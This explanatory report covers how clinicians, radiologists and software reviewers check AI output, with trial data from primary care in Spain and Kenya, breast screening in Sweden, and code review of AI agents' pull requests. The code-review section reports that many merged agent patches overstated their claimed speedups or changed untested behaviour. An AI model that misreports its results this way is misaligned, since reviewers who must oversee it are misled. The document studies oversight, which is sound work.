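A doctor reading a written case gets all the facts at once, but in a consultation the doctor has to ask for them, so AI advice can influence the questions as well as the conclusion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and patients played by an AI model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

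In 140 of the consultations, a separate AI system listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The system is made by Medsys AI, a company listed among the authors' affiliations. In the other 120, the system still produced suggestions, but the doctors couldn't see them. At the end of each consultation, the doctors submitted up to three diagnoses. These included a correct diagnosis in 75% of the consultations with visible advice and 65% of those without it.

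The system's top suggestion was wrong in more than a third of the consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 57% of consultations when they could see it (29 of 51) and 40% when they couldn't (19 of 47). The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that seeing the advice caused more errors.

The 40% matters to anyone who relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes, because these doctors made the same errors as the system without being influenced by it, much as Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs with the same faults. The doctors and the system had received the same answers to the same questions, and the cases were hard for both. Some of the radiologists who "followed" wrong advice in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues would probably have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. Automation bias therefore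 explains only part of m, and a warning about it would not reduce the rest.

The advice seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, accuracy was 8 points lower with advice. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory. They classed a case as hard if the doctors without advice did badly on it, which exaggerates the benefit on hard cases and the harm on easy ones.

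None of the experiments described so far compared doctors who had plenty of time with doctors who had little. A hurried doctor plausibly misses more wrong advice, but these studies provide almost no evidence on how much more. Cusacovich and colleagues looked at how many consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours. The benefit of the AI appeared smaller after a busy spell, but this could be due to chance. Consultations also took 11% longer with the AI's advice, averaging about six minutes instead of five and a half.

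### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and has a reason to look again if they differ. Some direct evidence comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers responded to classroom scenarios either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Those who responded first were less susceptible to misleading advice.

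The paper also describes how this could backfire, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it even against good advice. There is some evidence of this in medicine. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy significantly if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all if they came afterwards. Judging first may therefore lead doctors to reject more bad advice but also more good advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If the software is correct in 98% of cases, a hospital could lose more from doctors rejecting good advice than it gains from doctors rejecting bad advice.

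The order also affects the AI's output. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared having a diagnostic model give the first opinion with having it give a second opinion in response to the clinician's. In a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when it went second. For recommended next steps, the overlap was complete in 24% and 52% of cases, respectively.

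The doctor's diagnosis thus often influenced the AI's second opinion. The sample was small, but a difference of this size is unlikely to be chance. Clinicians may not notice this influence, since 97% of those who received a second opinion agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own diagnoses. If the AI is partly repeating what the doctor told it, its agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Software could avoid this by recording the doctor's diagnosis but withholding it from the model until it has produced its own.

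### An AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, an AI system called AI Consult checks the clinician's diagnosis and choice of treatment, which reverses the usual roles. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. The sound was a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri credited the tool and said that on any other day "that child would have just gone home".

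AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o each time the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged, so the AI verifies decisions but cannot overrule them.

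*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the officers at each clinic to receive it. For the rest, the tool silently recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 officers. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

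In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These are large effects for a check that takes little time. But OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians' ratings were also noisy, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance.

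At first, officers often left the problems the tool found unresolved. During the first month, officers with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance. At the start, 35–40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues at each clinic to coach the officers, and showed each officer how their own rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda also made the tool faster, so coaching and feedback may not explain the whole drop. Individual feedback had a similar effect on the pairs in Cymek's experiments.

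The timing of the check mattered too. Penda had considered running it only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but in testing, officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda therefore moved the check earlier, before the officer had committed to a plan.

The AI also missed errors. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where its final verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The model can check only what the officer types, so it can't take into account a symptom the officer doesn't notice or record.

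Fewer recorded errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Of the 103 officers who treated them, 52 had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Small benefits are hard to detect in primary care because most patients recover whatever the officer does.

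In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. It rated only 82 alerts neutral or bad, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice.

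Doctors in the laboratory mostly erred by accepting wrong advice, while officers in Kenya more often failed to act fully on good advice. One likely reason is that the officers had already made a decision when the alert appeared, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The officers also had a patient in front of them and, in this trial, no extra incentives to use the tool. Their visits lasted a median of 11 minutes, including the examination, compared with the 12.5 minutes that physicians in Pakistan had for each case on paper.

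An AI checker's clear advantage over a human one is its low running cost. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, while each double check at the children's hospital in Sydney took more than six minutes of the second nurse's time. Under the cost rule, a check this cheap can be worth running even if it prevents very few errors. That figure excludes the cost of building the tool and coaching the officers, and the earlier study suggests that the check did little without the coaching.

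### Rarer errors and a second clinician

Wrong advice was far more common in most of these experiments than it should be in ordinary care. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. As in the simulation with nurses, such frequent errors may help doctors catch a larger share of them than they would at work. But doctors may also catch more errors at work because they can examine the patient again, order another test or wait a day, and because a mistake could hurt someone. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

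How much a second clinician could help also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose AI advice is wrong in 4% of cases, roughly the share of unsafe alerts in Kenya, and the treating doctor follows 40% of the wrong advice. Then 1.6 patients in 100 receive the wrong care as a result. A colleague who catches 30% of these errors, close to the share second nurses caught in the 2026 simulation, would prevent about one error per 200 patients. A second check could therefore be worthwhile for chemotherapy, but would be hard to justify for a sore throat.

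The 30% figure comes from nurses checking medicines, because none of these trials had a second clinician check the first one's decision. The trials show that trained professionals miss many wrong recommendations when they verify the advice themselves, but not that a colleague would stop them. The treating doctor may also trust the colleague too much. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they believed the same wrong advice came from an AI system or a human expert.

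## Two readers and AI in breast screening

In much of Europe, two people already checked every breast-screening image before AI arrived. But radiologists are scarce and most images show healthy breasts, so researchers have tested whether AI can do some of the second person's work.

### How double reading works

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast, and a screening examination usually includes two views of each breast. In double reading, two specialists, usually radiologists, each look at the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A recall is a false alarm if the woman doesn't have cancer.

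Reading screening images is a separate job from treating patients. Double reading can therefore show what a second verifier adds to a first, but not whether a separate verifier does better than the doctor who will act on the result.

Programmes differ in whether the second reader sees the first one's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 43 screening centres in England. The software generally hid the verdict at 14 centres, and the second reader could see it at 23. The other six used both methods.

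If the readers disagree, some English centres ask a third reader to decide, and others ask a group of two or more. One region of the Netherlands recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall.

### What the second reader adds

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 examinations from that Dutch region. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who couldn't see the first verdicts, found another 82, which raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 examinations. They also raised false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, or about six more for each extra cancer.

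Both readers missed 168 other cancers. The staff who took the X-rays spotted six of these, and the other 162 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The first readers therefore missed 250 cancers in total. The second readers caught 82 of them, so q was about 33%, close to the figure for nurses in the 2026 simulation.

But some of the interval cancers were not visible on the earlier images. Lång and colleagues, who ran a Swedish trial of AI in screening, cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs at the previous screening. If only those count as misses, q was between 60% and 70%.

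A second reader can find more cancers without causing more false alarms. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers about 258,000 Danish mammograms. First readers alone found 63.7% of cancers, and double reading with arbitration found 73.9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 2% in both cases. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a smaller gain in a Spanish programme of 28,636 women, where two readers found 148 cancers and one reader found 137. That difference could be due to chance.

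The second reading is cheap compared with the harm from a missed cancer. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a Dutch screening examination at €66 in 2014, with less than 10% going to the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second costs at most €3.30 per examination, or about €4,000 per extra cancer found. This excludes the cost of testing women after false alarms.

The second reader may be less valuable than they appear, for two reasons. The first readers knew that a colleague would also look, and they might have been more careful if they had been working alone. The cancers that only the second reader found were also less aggressive on average. Of the invasive ones, 59% had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the invasive cancers the first reader found. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

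### Whether to hide the first verdict

In England, seeing the first reader's verdict made second readers more likely to agree with a recall. Among women attending their first screening, second readers backed 74.7% of the first reader's recalls when they could see them and 69.8% when they couldn't. But when the first reader had passed the images as normal, second readers recalled about 2.3% of the women either way. The primed readers were therefore no worse at disagreeing with a "normal" verdict, whereas the primed checkers in Cymek's simulated chemical plant found fewer defects.

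It still matters if second readers agree too readily with recalls, because an agreed recall usually skips arbitration. When second readers couldn't see the first reader's verdict, 3.96% of women were recalled after arbitration, compared with 4.16% when they could, and the share of women found to have cancer was about the same. The difference in recalls may have another cause, because first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid their verdicts, and hiding a verdict can't affect the person who gives it.

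An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found a larger effect in a programme without arbitration. Double reading caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's verdict and 76% when they could.

The first reader's reputation may also influence the second reader. In Scotland, the software initially hides the first reader's verdict but lets the second reader look at it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers there agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Pairs who agreed more often didn't find significantly fewer cancers, but the study covered only 11 readers at one service.

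### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could select the images that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

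1. An AI system called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. The second reader sees the first one's verdict, as in ordinary screening in that region.
3. The radiologists can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marks suspicious spots, but the radiologists look at the images before they turn on the marks.
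4. The radiologists decide whom to recall. They have instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding is an obvious false alarm.

Only 7.2% of the examinations scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found, false alarms and workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the final results after two years of follow-up:

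| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists but estimated, assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour, that the procedure had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work over the first 80,000 women in the trial.

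The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% less to 18% more common. The procedure therefore stayed within the accepted limit, but the trial doesn't show that it prevents interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light in the next two years. Finding them early may have helped the women, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm. It is reassuring that 53 of the 76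 were invasive and that the trial found no increase in the least aggressive non-invasive cancers.

### Why fewer second readings did no harm

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by risk score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 306 of whom received no score:

| AI risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,000 |
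| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The small group that the AI selected for two readers included 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. If a second reader had also checked everyone else and increased the number of cancers found by 13%, as in the Netherlands, that would have added about five cancers to the 36 in the first two rows. Finding each one would have taken roughly 7,700 readings. In the Dutch programme, where the second reader checked everyone, each extra cancer took about 1,200 readings.

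This applies the third position's cost rule, using a measured risk instead of a guess. A screening programme can measure the risk because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal most errors.

The trial can't show how many cancers the omitted second readings would have found, because it compared two workflows that differed in several ways. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, but the radiologists in that group also saw risk scores and marks, and had special instructions for the riskiest cases. No group had AI support and two readers for everyone, and none had a single reader without AI. The AI may have helped the remaining reader enough to more than make up for the loss of the other. Even so, the trial shows that a programme can drop the second human reading for more than nine in ten women without finding fewer cancers, if a good AI system selects the cases and supports the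 remaining reader.

Unlike many of the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, these radiologists didn't simply follow the AI. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 39% of the women the AI placed in the riskiest 1%. The false-alarm rate stayed steady, which Lång and colleagues take as a sign that the AI caused no harmful automation bias, but that rate reflects only errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman because the AI flagged her. A low score could also make a radiologist look less carefully and miss a cancer. Interval cancers did not become more common, which is the best evidence against a large effect of this kind.

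All the readings took place at one unit, with one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. Most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A programme with less experienced readers might lose more by leaving them to read alone.

### AI in place of one reader

In MASAI, AI selected the cases for a second radiologist. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as the second reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system each read the images of 55,581 women in Stockholm without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found:

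| Readers | Examinations flagged | False alarms after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,447 | 269 |

When AI replaced one of the two radiologists, screening found 4% more cancers and produced slightly fewer false alarms. The radiologist and the AI together flagged 21% more examinations than two radiologists did, which suggests that they flagged different things. The discussions then removed most of the extra flags.

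Because every woman had all three readings, the figures also give an estimate of what the second radiologist added. Adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and AI led to eight more cancers being found, or one for about every 6,900 extra readings. This is similar to the rough estimate for the women with one reader in MASAI. Adding AI to two radiologists led to 19 more cancers being found than with two radiologists alone.

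The replacement was only a calculation, however. Both radiologists still read every examination, so the study didn't test whether they would read differently with AI as their only partner. The results for AI alone also depended on people, since two radiologists discussed every examination it flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that these radiologists were quicker to dismiss an examination that only the AI had flagged, because two radiologists had already read it and seen nothing wrong. That would mean the results undervalue the AI. Lunit, the company that makes the AI system, reimbursed the hospital's costs.

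Older software did less well as a replacement for the second reader. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* describes a British trial, CADET II, in which one reader with a computer aid found about as many cancers as two readers but recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers.

### How far the results agree

Recent trials differ in how much AI increased cancer detection. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers in MASAI but only 4% more in ScreenTrustCAD. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each examination, found 13.8% more with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combined the three results and estimated a 13% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The reviewers advise against using this average because the trials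 asked different questions. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from its different AI software, or from letting radiologists see the AI's information as they read.

Results from ordinary screening are also favourable, though they don't come from randomised trials. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that German screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with similar recall rates. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and radiologists' workload fell by a third.

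Replacing a reader with AI can create other work. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports a simulation with 275,900 past cases. AI reduced the human workload by 30–45% but raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3% to as much as 12.3%. England began a much larger test in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

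Some researchers would drop the first human reader too for low-risk scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal in which AI reads every scan and radiologists see only the high-risk ones. In a test on past scans, this reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. No human would check the low-risk scans, whereas every woman in MASAI had at least one human check.

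## Who reviews code written by AI agents, and with how much time

The reviewers of an AI agent's patch are harder to count than the readers in a breast-screening programme, none of whom made the images. If the agent is the patch's author, the developer who prompted it is a separate reviewer. But if the agent is a tool, like a very capable autocomplete, the developer is the author and is reviewing their own work.

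### Author or tool

Agarwal and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured who reviews agents' pull requests. They sampled 3,000 public GitHub repositories in which both people and agents had opened pull requests, and could retrieve 2,860 of them. For each merged pull request, they recorded which people had taken part in the review. They calculated the shares for each project and then averaged across projects, so that a few huge projects wouldn't dominate:

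| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who invoked the agent or wrote the code | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests get independent review more or less often than people's depends on whether the agent counts as a tool or as the author. If it counts as a tool, only the last two rows are independent review, and 25.4% of agents' pull requests get it, compared with 48.0% of people's. If it counts as the author, the developer who invoked it is also an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents' pull requests rises to 65.5%, while the figure for people's stays the same.

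When a developer asks GitHub's agent, Copilot, for a patch, GitHub does not count that developer's approval of it, so the developer is treated much like an author.

Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends more on the kind of error than on the label. As in the invoice example, a developer who made a mistaken request is unlikely to notice that mistake in the patch, but may well notice one the agent made in carrying out the request. By this reasoning, someone could have caught any mistake by the agent in 65.5% of its pull requests, but someone other than the requester could have caught any mistake in the request in only 25.4%.

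Even the higher figure may overstate how much code people review, because a person can take part in a review without judging the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* sorted people's review comments by purpose. On agents' pull requests, 26% of the comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error. On people's pull requests in the same repositories, the share was under 2%. Some of the developers in the 40.1% may have done little more than tell the agent what to do next.

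### Pull requests that nobody reviewed

Agents' code now gets more human attention than it did at first. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in the sample that Agarwal and colleagues studied had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% or so for people's pull requests. (The 34.5% in the table is higher because it covers the whole period and gives every project equal weight.)

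Most of this decline came from pull requests gaining a human reviewer, often the developer who had invoked the agent. The share that a second person examined grew only modestly, so the change was mainly from no human verification to self-verification.

Maintainers also seem to have saved their attention for riskier changes, as the third position recommends. Agents' changes to tests went without human review 69% of the time, compared with 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the share hardly varied with the type of change. Leaving test changes unreviewed is also risky, because a faulty test can let later bugs through.

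*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* gives a much bleaker picture. It covers 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People left a trace on only 5,350 of these pull requests, or 16%. (The shares here come from the counts, because the paper's text misprints one of its percentages.)

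Several differences between the studies help explain the gap, including when each group looked. The bleaker figures come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), who used it for *Habituation at the Gate*, date its reviews to roughly January to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues also found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests received no human review in mid-2025.

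The studies also counted reviews differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* treats a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read and silently approved it. It also includes unmerged pull requests in its counts, whereas Agarwal and colleagues measured review coverage only for merged ones.

The measured rate of human review also depends on which repositories are included. Agarwal and colleagues left out projects where only agents or only people had opened pull requests. When *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* applied a similar restriction, the share of agents' pull requests with recorded human participation rose from 16% to 30.1%. The share for people's pull requests in those repositories was 30.8%. A lack of visible human review is therefore common in these projects whoever writes the code, and the low figure for agents isn't good evidence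 that maintainers accept AI code without checking it.

### What happens as reviewers gain experience

The number of reviews doesn't measure how carefully people did them. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and their requests for changes fell by half.

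Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who have approved many sound patches start approving by reflex. This would resemble the result of Conte and Jacobs's experiment, in which people checked a document less carefully if a reliable colleague had checked it first.

But the agents may have improved. All of them received updates during 2025, and the study doesn't measure code quality. Reviewers should approve better code more often and comment on it less, so the drop in comments doesn't distinguish carelessness from justified trust as well as the researchers suggest.

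Two findings suggest that better agents don't fully explain the rise in approval. Approval tracked the number of agent patches a reviewer had seen more closely than the date, although the two are hard to separate over seven months. The patches also didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't just getting easier ones. Approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient overall but fits both habituation and better agents.

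Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agents' code was spreading in their data, and they present this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found in theirs, where review was weakening. Both results can be right, because a project can make sure that somebody looks at every agent patch while each person looks less closely.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. A growing backlog is a more plausible explanation than ten extra hours of reading, because reviewers were writing fewer comments. A backlog would mean that they were short of time.

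### A company that doubled its output

None of these studies timed anyone reading code, so the best evidence on time pressure comes from workloads. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for coding tools without limiting their use.

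The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Total pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

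Review changed a great deal over the study:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%, but there were so many more pull requests that this meant far more silent approvals. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed feedback, and they handled most of the extra work by approving without comment.

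Comments are an imperfect sign of careful review, since a reviewer can read closely and approve without commenting, or leave a trivial comment. But it's hard to see how reviewers could have read twice as many pull requests, each of them longer, with the same care in the same time. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed also grew about ninefold, if the growth in volume and the fall in human review are measured from roughly the same starting point.

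However, reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. This fits a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, in which many said AI-authored changes are harder to approve. Review became thinner for all the company's code because the same busy people reviewed both kinds.

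The company was unusually keen on AI, and its growth in output may be close to the most that other firms can expect. A firm where AI adds less code would have a milder review problem, but one with fewer reviewers to spare could have the same problem after a smaller increase.

Lack of time is a problem for both separate review and self-verification. A separate reviewer with twice the workload may approve code with little checking. A rule requiring two reviews, like the one Amazon reportedly introduced for its critical systems, would take even more reviewer time, which this company already lacked. Developers who verify their own work also have less time to check each pull request if they open 44 a month rather than 21.

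Agarwal and colleagues also analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. In practitioners' common account of how this happens, reviewers with too many pull requests start to skim, and the polished look of AI-written code makes skimming feel safe. Because they skim, they learn less about the code and become worse at reviewing the next change. These are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, but the first step matches what He and colleagues measured.

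AI reviewers don't necessarily save people time. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. In projects that adopted it, pull requests written by people got through review faster. But those projects also received more pull requests, and at first their maintainers had more reviewing to do. The number of contributions from automated accounts stayed higher, and these took longer to merge. Nearly all of them came from simple rule-based programs, such as ones that update a project's dependencies, so the effect on AI agents' patches could be different.

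### What reverts can't show

He and colleagues looked for signs that lighter review was letting more errors through. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than before. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

This is reassuring about sudden disasters, but developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Code that rounds invoice prices wrongly might go unnoticed until an accountant checks the books months later. By then, other code may depend on the faulty change, so developers would write a fix instead of reverting it. AI tools make such fixes easier, which could reduce reverts even if the number of errors rose.

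The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays steady. As developers' output rose 1.8-fold, their reverts rose 1.4-fold, so the company undid more changes than before even though the share it reverted fell.

Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than output. The researchers had no access to the company's records of reported problems, so they couldn't tell whether developers were finally clearing old faults, which would be a benefit of AI, or repairing new ones, which would be a drawback. They conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and they accept that they may have missed defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

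Reverts would also be expected to stay flat if human review had never caught many serious errors, or if the automated reviewers had caught the errors that people no longer did. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it didn't measure what either kind of reviewer caught.

A more direct method is to run the merged code again. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes that agents wrote to make software faster or less wasteful. They re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

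In one merged change, the agent Devin reported cutting a calculation in the scheduling program Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the speed test, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived. The change may have worked well, but nobody reported repeating the measurement, and the record contains no other sign that either maintainer checked the claimed speedup.

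These results don't give a miss rate, which would require knowing how many faulty changes the maintainers rejected. Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected changes and could confirm the claimed improvement in only six, so the maintainers may have rejected many faulty ones. But Qi and colleagues chose the accepted and rejected changes by different rules and tested the rejected ones less thoroughly, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

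Maintainers' decisions depended heavily on reputation. They accepted 31% to 37% of changes from agents with little or no record of success in the repository, but 70% from agents with a good record. Past success is useful evidence when nobody has time to measure a speed-up, but trusting it can also make a second check less careful.

### Whether an AI reviewer is a separate verifier

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI did most of the code review that people left undone. Whether this preserved separate verification depends on what the AI reviewer adds.

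An AI reviewer has some of the independence that people want from a colleague. It has no deadline and no bug to close, and it can start within minutes at any hour. But it often gets the changed code without an explanation of what the developer wanted, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the patch. It also can't be held accountable, so a person still has to be responsible for the merge.

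Developers act on a minority of AI reviewers' suggestions. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified developers' responses to about 31,000 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and found that they accepted 36.4%. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those people suggested. The AI figures differ partly because Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if it survived in the merged code.

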